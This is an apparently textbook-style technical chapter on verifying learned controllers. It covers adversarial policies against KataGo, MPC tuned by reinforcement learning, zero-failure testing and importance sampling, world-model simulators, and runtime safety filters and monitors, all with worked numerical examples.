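A plan can fail even when every prediction in it is correct. The rules of Go are known exactly, so a Go program can predict the board after any sequence of moves. But it cannot search to the end of most games, so it relies on a network to estimate the value of the positions where its search stops, and those estimates can be wrong.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to defeat such programs, including KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The opponents won by exploiting blind spots rather than by playing strong Go. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but according to the paper there was no known earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. The program predicted the boards correctly, so the fault must lie in its value estimates or in which moves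 it searched.

Suppose two plans collect the same reward and end in states with true values of 10 and 2, which the network estimates as 10 and 12. The search picks the second plan, even if the model predicts every step perfectly. The shorter the plan, the more its estimated total depends on the estimated value of its final state. With three-step plans, a constant reward and a discount factor of 0.95, that value accounts for about 86 percent of the total.

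The planner's search favours states whose value the network overestimates, so it may find some of the controller's weaknesses even though a cooling plant has no opponent looking for them. Robust MPC uses a terminal set where this planner uses a value network, and a proof covers what happens after the plan ends. A learned value can still guide such a planner towards good plans, as long as each plan must also end in the terminal set.

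The attacks exploited cyclic groups, which are rings of connected stones, and KataGo's developers responded by adding adversarial training. According to a later public post cited in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Another team tried a different network architecture. Training on known attacks can correct the network's value estimates for similar positions, but without a proof nobody knows which other positions the network misjudges.

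### Tuning a planner by model-free learning

Reinforcement learning can also adjust a planner instead of training a policy network. *MPCritic* (2025) starts from the observation that MPC defines a Q-value:

Q(x, u) = the lowest total of step costs plus final value V, over all plans that start in x with action u

The planner takes the action with the lowest Q. Q is calculated from a model, a step cost and a final value V, each of which can be fixed or learned separately. An engineer could take the model from measurements of the plant and let reinforcement learning adjust the other two. According to *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025), Gros and Zanon showed in 2020 that an MPC problem with suitable parameters can reproduce the optimal policy, so the planner's structure need not reduce performance.

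Controllers that plan while they run appeal to verifiers because their limits, terminal set and plan remain visible after training. In their comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues write that controllers with a fixed structure, tuned by a statistical search over their parameters, inherit their properties from that structure. This holds only if the tuning does not change anything that the proof of those properties depends on.

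Suppose the one-step planner is trained by trial and error, and u = −0.5x earns more reward than u = −0.4x. Training can produce the better policy by lowering the weight on effort from 1.75 to 1.2, or by keeping the weight and changing the model from 1.1x + u to 1.375x + u. Both changes give the same actions and therefore the same reward, so training does not favour the one that keeps the model accurate. With the altered model, the planner predicts that x = 0.8 will go to 0.7, but the plant will go to between 0.4 and 0.56. The error bound rises from 0.1 to 0.375, and the tightened limits in the earlier table no longer support a proof. The controller itself is safe, but a verifier would need a separate model to show this.

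*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two approaches to training a planner. Aligned learning makes each part of the planner approximate its counterpart in the real problem, so the model should predict the plant's behaviour. Closed-loop learning adjusts all the parts to increase total reward, and the survey notes that the model then need not fit the plant's expected behaviour. A verifier should ask which approach the supplier used before drawing conclusions from a predicted path. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model, error bound, tightened constraints and terminal set, and let learning change only the cost.

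The search can also be made easier to verify. *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (2023) uses PPO or SAC to tune the parameters of a quadratic optimisation problem, and runs the solver for a fixed number of iterations. The controller is then equivalent to a recurrent network of known length, and stopping the solver early is part of its definition. Its parameters don't come from a predictive model, so a closed-loop proof needs a separate model, as it does for any model-free policy.

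Another option is to run a robust planner offline on many states and train a policy network to copy it. The verifier can then check the copy with the tools for policy networks. Schoellig and colleagues report that engineers have used such copies in power electronics, robots and production-grade car control units, because they run fast and always take the same time. If a network provably stays within 0.02 of the planner's action on the one-variable plant, that difference counts as extra model error, so the planner must allow for an error of 0.12 per step. The three limits on its predicted states then shrink to 0.88, 0.796 and 0.737.

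## Estimating failure rates when no model is trusted

Robust planning needs a bound on the model's error, and for some plants nobody can justify one. The verifier can still run the closed loop many times and count failures, whether the controller is a policy network, a planner or a decision tree.

Suppose the controller fails in a fraction p of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject any value of p that would have made this outcome unlikely, say less than 5 percent probable. To support the claim that p is below 0.001, the number of runs must satisfy

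0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so 2,995 failure-free runs support a failure probability below one in a thousand at 95 percent confidence. In general, n failure-free runs support a failure probability below about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Supporting a claim of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs. At one minute per run, testing takes about 50 hours for one in a thousand and almost six years for one in a million. If one run fails, supporting the one-in-a-thousand claim takes about 4,740 runs in total instead of 2,995.

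### Conditions on the trials

The calculation assumes independent runs. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 test runs a day for 30 days and slips only when the floor is wet, and a wet floor stays wet all day. The tester has 3,000 runs but only 30 independent observations of the floor. Thirty days without a failure are compatible with failures on up to 9.5 percent of days.

The controller must also stay fixed, because each retraining requires new runs, as it does for conformal calibration. Choosing among candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose a supplier has 20 controllers, each with a failure probability of exactly 0.001. Each has a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, so the supplier has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one controller it can submit with no failures.

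Test runs must include each condition as often as it occurs in operation. A tester who runs the gentle policy u = −0.15x on the one-variable plant only under a normal load, with a = 1.1, will never see a failure. The policy may still fail in most runs under the heaviest load, and if those runs make up 2 percent of operation, the failure rate could then be close to 2 percent. So even counting failures requires the tester either to know how often each condition occurs or to draw the test runs from operation itself, though it doesn't require knowing how the plant moves from state to state.

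### Looking for rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures more common during testing, then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change. Suppose the gentle policy starts from x = 0.62 and runs for ten steps. At each step the load is heavy (a = 1.2) with probability 0.2 and light (a = 1.0) otherwise, independently of earlier steps. Heavy loads multiply x by 1.05 and light ones by 0.85, so the plant crosses its limit only if all ten loads are heavy. This has probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so a tester who only counts failures would need about ten million runs to expect one.

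If the tester instead chooses heavy loads with probability 0.8, about 107 of every 1,000 runs fail. Ten heavy loads are (0.2/0.8)¹⁰ times as likely in operation as in this test, so each failure counts as roughly a millionth of a failure. Adding up these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability in operation, with a standard error of about 9 percent of that probability.

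The tester must be able to set the load and must know the true probability of each load, but doesn't need equations for the plant. The estimated failure probability is very sensitive to the load probabilities. If heavy loads really occur with probability 0.3, the failure probability is 58 times as high. If the load never changes within a run, the failure probability is 20 percent.

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures without estimating their total probability. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the controller. The adversary chooses disturbances, such as the load or the sensor noise, and earns reward for causing a failure and for choosing disturbances that are probable in operation. In the example, it should find the sequence of ten heavy loads. That sequence alone has a probability of one in ten million, so the total failure probability is at least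 that high. If the adversary finds no failure, the test gives no upper bound on the failure probability, because a better adversary might have found a failure.

The adversary needs the probability of each disturbance and a simulator that it can reset and whose disturbances it can control, but it doesn't need access to the simulator's code. Testers can rarely produce a gust of wind or a burst of sensor noise on demand with real equipment, so they usually run both kinds of search in a simulator, and the results then depend on a model. Marzari and colleagues list estimating rare-event probabilities over long horizons among the field's open problems.

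### Evaluating a new policy with old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an older one. The simplest form is again importance sampling, applied here to the actions. The evaluator weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The plant's transition probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel, much as they drop out of the policy gradient, and the evaluator needs no model of the environment.

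Suppose the old policy chose gentle or hard braking at random, with equal probability, at each of ten steps, and the new policy always brakes hard. Only recorded runs with hard braking at all ten steps can be used to evaluate the new policy. About one run in 1,024 qualifies, so 10,000 recorded runs contain about ten usable ones. Even if none of those ten failed, the new policy's failure probability could be as high as 26 percent.

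The evaluator must know how likely the old policy was to take each recorded action, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one would take in the same state. Because u = −0.4x always takes the same action in a given state, its records can't be used to evaluate u = −0.5x with this method. The plant must also have stayed the same since the recording.

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the enormous weights by training a value function for the new policy on the recorded transitions. An evaluator can also fit an environment model to the records and run the new policy in it. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, compared these two approaches on a simulated running task and a simulated walking task. They trained 45 policies for each task with SAC, PPO and TD3 (another model-free algorithm), then used each method to try to pick the best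 policy from a smaller pool. On a normalised scale, the policy picked by fitted Q evaluation fell short of the best one by 0.19 on the running task and 0.13 on the walking task. The policy picked using the learned model fell short by 0.0004 on the running task and 0.07 on the walking task.

The learned model could rank policies well even though it estimated the best walking policy's total reward at 137 instead of 171, because an error that affects all policies equally cancels in a comparison. But as the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies, the shortfall on the walking task rose from 0.047 to 0.083, because picking the top-rated policy tends to pick an overrated one, as it does with plans. A ranking also doesn't measure how often the best policy fails.

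### Guarantees that come with a learning algorithm

Some model-free algorithms have theorems behind them. *Towards verifiable and safe model-free reinforcement learning* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate) describes the aim of this work as guaranteeing given requirements during and after learning. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) presents an algorithm with a proof for some cases.

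The user writes a requirement, such as "never enter the restricted zone, and keep returning to the charger", in linear temporal logic, a formal language for properties of whole runs. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks a run's progress towards the requirement step by step. If the robot enters the restricted zone, the automaton moves to a state from which the run can no longer succeed. The learner treats the plant's state and the automaton's state as one state, and receives a reward whenever the automaton makes a move that counts towards the requirement. Q-learning can then proceed as usual, without transition probabilities.

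For a plant with finitely many states, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening prove that the algorithm converges to a policy with the highest possible probability of meeting the requirement. The algorithm also calculates this probability during learning, and they call the result a certificate. For continuous states, they acknowledge that theoretical guarantees are not possible in general, but they use neural networks and show by experiment that the algorithm finds policies that meet the requirement. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover a network that reads laser distances or camera images.

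Even with finitely many states, convergence is guaranteed only if training continues without end, and a supplier stops training at some point. Suppose a shortcut leads into the restricted zone with probability 0.001, and the learner tries it 500 times. There is a 61 percent chance that none of those trials enters the zone. The delivered policy may then use the shortcut, and a success probability calculated from the same 500 trials would not reflect the risk either. This is consistent with the theorem, because further training would eventually correct the policy.

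The discount factor can also undermine the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) shows that a related method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is sufficiently close to one. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in one step with probability 0.9 or in 20 steps with certainty, and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. With γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.89 and the safe one 0.82, so the learner chooses the risky route. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.98, so it chooses the safe one. How close to one the discount factor must be depends on the probabilities and path lengths, which a model-free learner doesn't have.

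A verifier should therefore test the delivered policy like any other. The automaton still helps, because it gives an exact rule for deciding whether a recorded run has broken a safety requirement.

### Learned world models as test environments

Running thousands of hardware trials is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly test policies inside learned world models. The policy chooses an action based on generated camera images, the model generates the next images, and the process repeats.

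Waymo (2026) announced such a model for its driverless cars in February 2026, the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's route, and create events the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This could expose failures that would not appear in millions of miles of ordinary driving. But engineers can use those failures to estimate a failure rate only if they know how often such events occur. The announcement includes no figures comparing simulated outcomes with real ones.

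Robot researchers have published comparisons of the success rates predicted in simulation with those measured on real robots. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line, even if the rates don't agree. For example, a simulator that predicts 40, 50 and 60 percent for policies that really achieve 70, 80 and 90 percent has a perfect correlation.

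*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a Google video generator to simulate a two-armed robot. It compares the simulator's predictions for eight policies and five tasks with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Its runs lasted only eight seconds, and in one an object appeared from nowhere beside the gripper.

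Several other projects report high correlations with hardware results. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses a model trained on a robot's undirected play. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a model that predicts touch as well as vision, and shows that also training it on state information helps. *ProWorld* (2026) tests policies in runs that often last more than half a minute. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, but its model replays actions recorded on the real robot, so it doesn't test how a policy would react to the generated images. The recorded actions may also show how the real run went.

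| Study | Sample | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy under several kinds of scene change | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 60 scenes for each combination | 0.885 on average; 0.602 without state information |
| *ProWorld* | 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |

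These samples are small, so by a standard approximation a correlation of 0.95 across 12 pairs is compatible with a true value as low as 0.83. Mixing tasks can also raise the correlation, because a simulator that predicts only which tasks are hard will score well even if it cannot distinguish between policies.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by comparing five policies within each task, using a conventional simulator as the reference. The best of seven world models reached an average correlation of 0.597, and two had negative correlations. Rerunning the reference simulator gave 0.942.

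They also changed scenes slightly at points where a policy began to fail. The world models understated the change in success rate in 95.2 percent of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A verifier who relied on these models to find the limits of safe operation would set those limits too wide.

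Many models also show success where the real robot fails. For a policy that never succeeds on hardware, the line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results gives a predicted success rate of 10.5 percent, down from 18.4 percent before the developers added failed runs to the training data. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show completed tasks after failed grasps. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) finds that its world models make tasks look easier, in a small comparison with five real runs per policy and task. Models can also underestimate success, as Choromanski and colleagues found. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that pretrained models tend to do this, and that pouring is particularly hard for them to predict. A verifier therefore can't apply one standard correction to every world model.

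The program that scores the videos also makes errors. In a check described in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), an automated judge correctly labelled all 24 successful runs but only 18 of 24 failures. At that detection rate, a true failure rate of 20 percent would appear as 15 percent.

World models are more dependable for finding failures that testers then confirm. Choromanski and colleagues generated hazardous scenes and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with scissors still inside. They rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

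When a model-free controller is tested in a world model, the result depends on that model's accuracy. If a PPO policy completes 3 million independent simulated runs without a failure, its failure probability in the simulator is below one in a million, with about 95% confidence. Applying that estimate to the real plant requires a bound on the model's error, as a closed-loop proof does.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

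A tester can instead measure how far the simulator is wrong about the outcome. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of them on hardware. Their estimate of the success rate is

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the repeated scenes

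Suppose the policy succeeds in 82 percent of all simulated scenes. In 60 scenes that the tester repeats on hardware, it succeeds 48 times in simulation and 42 times in reality, a difference of 10 percentage points. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 72 percent. The method remains valid with a poor simulator, provided the scenes come from the conditions that the claim covers.

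The estimate is more precise when simulated results correlate closely with real ones. If both have the same variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than the variance of the real results only if ρ is above 0.5. With 60 paired trials of a robot arm and a conventional physics simulator, Badithela and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 for one policy, and the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by more than 25 percent. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 percent. When they restricted that policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer reduced the number of hardware trials needed.

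Ariq and Ahmad tried a related correction with learned models. They started pairs of policies from the same states so that the model's errors for the two might cancel. After 500 steps the errors were almost uncorrelated, probably because the policies had followed different paths. With 64 runs in the original environment, they could certify 13.2 percent of their choices on the running task and none on the walking task.

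Correction helps least when failures are rare. The real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by at most the fraction of scenes in which the policy succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. Suppose the policy never fails in a million simulated runs, and 60 paired trials reveal no such disagreement. By the zero-failure rule, disagreements could still occur in up to 4.9 percent of scenes, so the tester can conclude only that the real failure rate is below about 5 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand again takes about 3,000 trials on the real plant.

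## Monitoring and overriding the controller during operation

Engineers can also put a safety filter between the controller and the plant. The filter replaces any proposed action that it cannot show to be safe, and it is small enough to verify even when the controller is not. The safety proof covers the filter and the plant, so it holds whatever the controller proposes. This works for both model-free and model-based controllers, but the filter needs its own model of the plant.

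### One decision on the one-variable plant

Suppose the filter for the one-variable plant uses the model 1.1x + u with an error of at most 0.1. At x = 0.8 the policy outputs u = 0.1. The model predicts 0.98, so the worst-case next state is 1.08, which is above the limit of 1. The filter lowers the action to 0.02, so that the worst-case next state is 0.88 + 0.02 + 0.1, which is exactly 1.

A filter works only if some action is acceptable in every state the plant can reach. This filter meets that condition because the familiar action −0.4x is always available and keeps the next state within 0.8. Every accepted action keeps the plant within the limit, so the same argument applies at the next step.

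If the actuator could supply only 0.15, the filter would have to intervene earlier, because at x = 1 even a full push could leave the plant at 1.05. The filter would have to keep |x| at or below 0.5, where a full push leads to at most 0.55 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5. Much of the work in designing a filter is finding this smaller set.

A filter also doesn't make a bad policy useful. If the policy proposes 0.1 at every step under a normal load (a = 1.1), the filter holds the plant at 0.9 indefinitely. The plant is safe there but never returns to its set point.

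### Four kinds of filter

A shield is a filter built from a finite model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The designers write a finite model, called an abstraction, that permits every change of level within those ranges. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against an environment that always picks the worst permitted flow, and finds the states from which the shield can always meet the requirements. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. The game has 602 states, and its size does not depend on the learner.

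A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the policy makes it. Replacement works with a policy that is already trained. The shield can substitute any safe action, or the policy's next safe choice if the policy ranks its actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation.

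Simplex, an older arrangement from control engineering, pairs the unverified controller with a simple, verified backup controller. It switches to the backup when the plant is about to leave the region where the backup can keep it safe. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes related methods for finding a safe backup controller for any given reinforcement learning policy.

A barrier-function filter takes the controller's proposed action and sends the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition at the next state, as in the worked example. It needs only a one-step prediction, but someone must find the barrier function beforehand.

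A predictive filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a terminal set. If it finds one, it leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the terminal set can be small, because planning enlarges the region from which the filter can certify safety. If the search fails, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows the rest of its last valid plan. Model predictive shielding, a version that needs less computation, only simulates a fixed backup policy after the proposed action. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the simulation shows that another half second at the same speed would leave too little room to stop, so the filter brakes now.

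The last column of the table shows the result of applying each filter to the decision at x = 0.8. The shield divides the state into cells of width 0.2 and the actions into steps of 0.1, so it must choose an action that is also safe at x = 1. The Simplex backup is u = −0.4x, and the predictive filter uses the robust planner's tightened limits.

| Filter | Model it needs | How it chooses a replacement | Action sent instead of 0.1 |
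|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-model shield | Finite abstraction that permits everything the plant may do | Any safe action, or the policy's highest-ranked safe one | −0.2 |
| Simplex | Model that supports a proof about the backup and its safe region | The backup controller's action | −0.32 |
| Barrier function | One-step prediction with an error bound | Nearest action that meets the barrier condition | 0.02 |
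| Predictive filter | Multi-step prediction with an error bound, and a terminal set | First action of a valid plan, as close as possible to the proposal | 0.02 |

All four fail if the model is wrong enough. With a = 1.5, the approved action of 0.02 takes the plant from 0.8 to 1.22. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the filter works. A shield may not signal the problem. If the water tank does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the shield, which then permits every action.

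### Detecting when the proof no longer applies

Fulton and Platzer generate two runtime checks from their closed-loop proof, each with its own proof of correctness. The controller monitor tests whether the verified design allows the proposed action. The model monitor tests, after each step, whether the plant moved as the equations allow. For example, if a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, the equations give a final speed of 11 metres per second and a distance of 5.25 metres. If a hill limits the car to 10.8 metres per second, the check fails. An exact comparison would fail constantly with real sensors, so the model has to include a tolerance.

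While the model monitor passes, the learner may use only the actions that the controller monitor allows. When the model monitor fails, the learner may try any action until a transition matches the equations again, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the permitted actions. A variant rewards the learner for returning to behaviour that the equations describe. In the cruise control task, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34 under the strongest disturbance, and from 3 to 2 under the weakest.

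That freedom suits a learner that must find its way out of an unfamiliar situation, but a fixed response, such as slowing to a stop, is easier to justify for a finished controller. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee for finished policies likewise requires a fallback policy known to be safe.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several candidate models, each with a controller proved safe under that model. The learner takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. It can also favour actions whose results will distinguish the candidates.

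Suppose the candidates for the one-variable plant are a = 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. At x = 0.8, the heaviest load, a = 1.2, limits the action to at most 0.04. If the learner takes that action and the plant moves to 0.92, only a = 1.1 fits. The next action can then be as high as −0.012, whereas the heaviest load would have required −0.104 or lower.

The theorem guarantees safety at every step if one of the candidate models is accurate throughout. If the load later rises to 1.2, the learner has already dropped the model that fits that load, and the action −0.012 takes the plant from 0.92 to 1.09. A load that can change during operation should therefore appear as a range within each model.

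Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that scaled the acceleration and stayed fixed within each episode. The method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method had 204.

### Filters for failures that are hard to write down

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Writing equations for loose sweets in a soft bag is extremely difficult, so they trained a world model on 1,300 recorded runs, 150 of which ended in a spill. They also trained a classifier to recognise latent states in which sweets have spilled.

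The classifier alone reacts too late, because a spill can become unavoidable before it is visible. The filter therefore uses a safety value

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z is the latent state, ℓ(z) is the classifier's score (negative for a failure), and the maximum is over actions. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation again, except that the controller may now choose its best action at each step. If V is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. A reinforcement learner estimates V inside the world model, along with a safety policy that takes the best action. In operation, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action and switches to the safety policy if V there is too low. The result resembles Simplex with a learned backup, a learned model and a learned switching rule.

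In a simulated task, the arm lifted a block from between two others. In one run, V was already negative at step 14, and the neighbouring blocks had fallen by step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent and raised safe completions from 64 to 80 percent. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues filtered a policy deliberately trained to grip the bag at the wrong end. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85 percent of the sweets. With it, some of the 15 runs still spilled sweets, but all except one of those lost less than 5 percent. Nakamura and colleagues state that even an exact solution for V would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and classifier.

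Gaps in a world model's training data can make a safety filter that relies on the model overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without examples of a simulated car entering a certain obstacle. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. The paper's filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that predict the next latent state, and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure that the filter must prevent.

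In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the failure rate was 41 percent with no filter, 30 percent with the original latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38 percent of actions and left 8 percent of attempts unfinished, compared with 7 percent and 1 percent for the original filter. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe again failed less often than the original filter.

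UNISafe uses conformal prediction to set its disagreement threshold. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones.

### Warning signals from each kind of learning

A controller with an environment model makes a prediction at every step that a monitor can compare with the next observation. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares this prediction error with two other signals on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. The prediction error rose sharply. Ensemble disagreement barely changed, because the networks all made similar wrong predictions. The third signal, which compares the value of an action with the value of what followed, stayed at zero for several steps because the value function had been trained in the same faulty model and was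 consistent with it. The filters that used the other two signals let the car crash, while the filter that used prediction error steered it away.

A model-free controller provides less to monitor than a model-based one. If the supplier includes a value network and the plant measures the reward, a monitor can track the value error r + γv(x′) − v(x). But it will miss any change that leaves the expected reward the same, such as the warehouse robot drifting left instead of right. A monitor can also look for unfamiliar inputs, but on the one-variable plant, a fault that raises a to 1.5 may not produce any, because 0.8 is an ordinary reading and only the step that follows it is unusual.

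The verifier can monitor a model-free controller by adding a separate model that predicts the next state, for instance by running 1.1x + u alongside the policy u = −0.4x, and comparing its predictions with what happens. The model can be crude, as long as engineers know how large its error is in normal operation. Some model-based methods don't provide a usable prediction error either. An MBPO policy may be delivered without its model, and MuZero's predicted latent states can diverge from the encoded ones even when nothing is wrong.

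Cao and Bansal's filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the predicted latent state, and acts on the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. When an error exceeds the radius, the filter aims for a larger radius at the next step, up to a cap set from calibration runs. They tested it on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures in 480 runs across four filters. When camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented failure in twice as many of the failing runs as the next-best filter.

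The accompanying theorem is much weaker than these results. It bounds the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, that bound is

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

for a run of T steps, and it holds for 75 percent of runs. For 100 steps, or about seven seconds, the share could be as high as 62 percent, and those steps could include the most dangerous ones. Cao and Bansal say plainly that the method reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal safety guarantee.

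### Missed, false and late alarms

Suppose a monitor on the one-variable plant raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds 0.1. A fault raises a to 1.5 while x = 0.24, and the policy proposes u = 0.5. The filter computes a worst case of 0.864 and accepts the action. The plant moves to 0.86 instead of the predicted 0.764. The error is 0.096, so the monitor raises no alarm. At the next step the filter permits u of at most −0.046, and applying that value moves the plant to 1.24. The monitor raises an alarm only after the plant is outside its limit.

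A threshold of 0.1|x| would have caught the fault one step earlier, at x = 0.86. Whether that is early enough depends on the control input applied next. The backup u = −0.4x would multiply x by 1.1 at each step and take the plant past its limit two steps later. A full push of u = −0.5 would reduce x to 0.79 and then to about 0.69. The fallback must therefore work under the fault that triggers it, and a proof based on the original model doesn't show that it will.

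Tighter thresholds also produce more false alarms. A monitor that checks 15 times a second, with a false alarm probability of 0.001 per check, raises 54 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one in 18,500 hours if the errors were independent, but prediction errors often are not. It would also delay a real alarm by two steps, which is too long in the example. False alarms can also keep the plant from completing its task. When Cao and Bansal introduced model errors in their simulated arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled.

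Simplifications made while deriving the checks in Fulton and Platzer's monitors can cause false alarms. If a check passes, though, the proof covers that step, provided the sensors report the true state.

### Checking again after an update

When a supplier retrains the policy or the plant wears, engineers must recheck each safety argument that relied on what changed. A proof about the filter and plant holds for any policy, so it remains valid after retraining as long as the filter stays in place. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a policy trained with a correcting shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must remain active in operation. Retraining invalidates a reachable set or certificate for the policy alone, as well as a conformal bound calibrated on the old policy's runs. Adding a filter can also invalidate the conformal bound, because the calibration runs may contain none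 of the filter's recovery actions. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem for their own theorem.

A change in the plant can invalidate the filter's proof. If wear reduces a car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 10 metres per second grows from 10 metres to 12.5. A filter that still assumes 10 metres will approve actions that lead to a crash.

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method includes updates that change the equations, the controller's conditions and the proof together, so that the theorem prover can check the new version. One update inserts a measured value, such as the braking force. Others add a disturbance or turn a fixed obstacle into a moving one. Fulton and Platzer recommend preparing these updates at design time because of the computation involved. Wang and Zhu's method, VELM, recomputes its shield each time it updates the learned model and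 policy.

Most latent safety filters have no proof to update. Nath and colleagues say these filters generally lack formal guarantees, and the one they tested on the rope task did worse than no protection. Retraining the world model can change what each latent state represents. Engineers then have to retrain the failure classifier and safety value, recalibrate the thresholds, and repeat the hardware tests.
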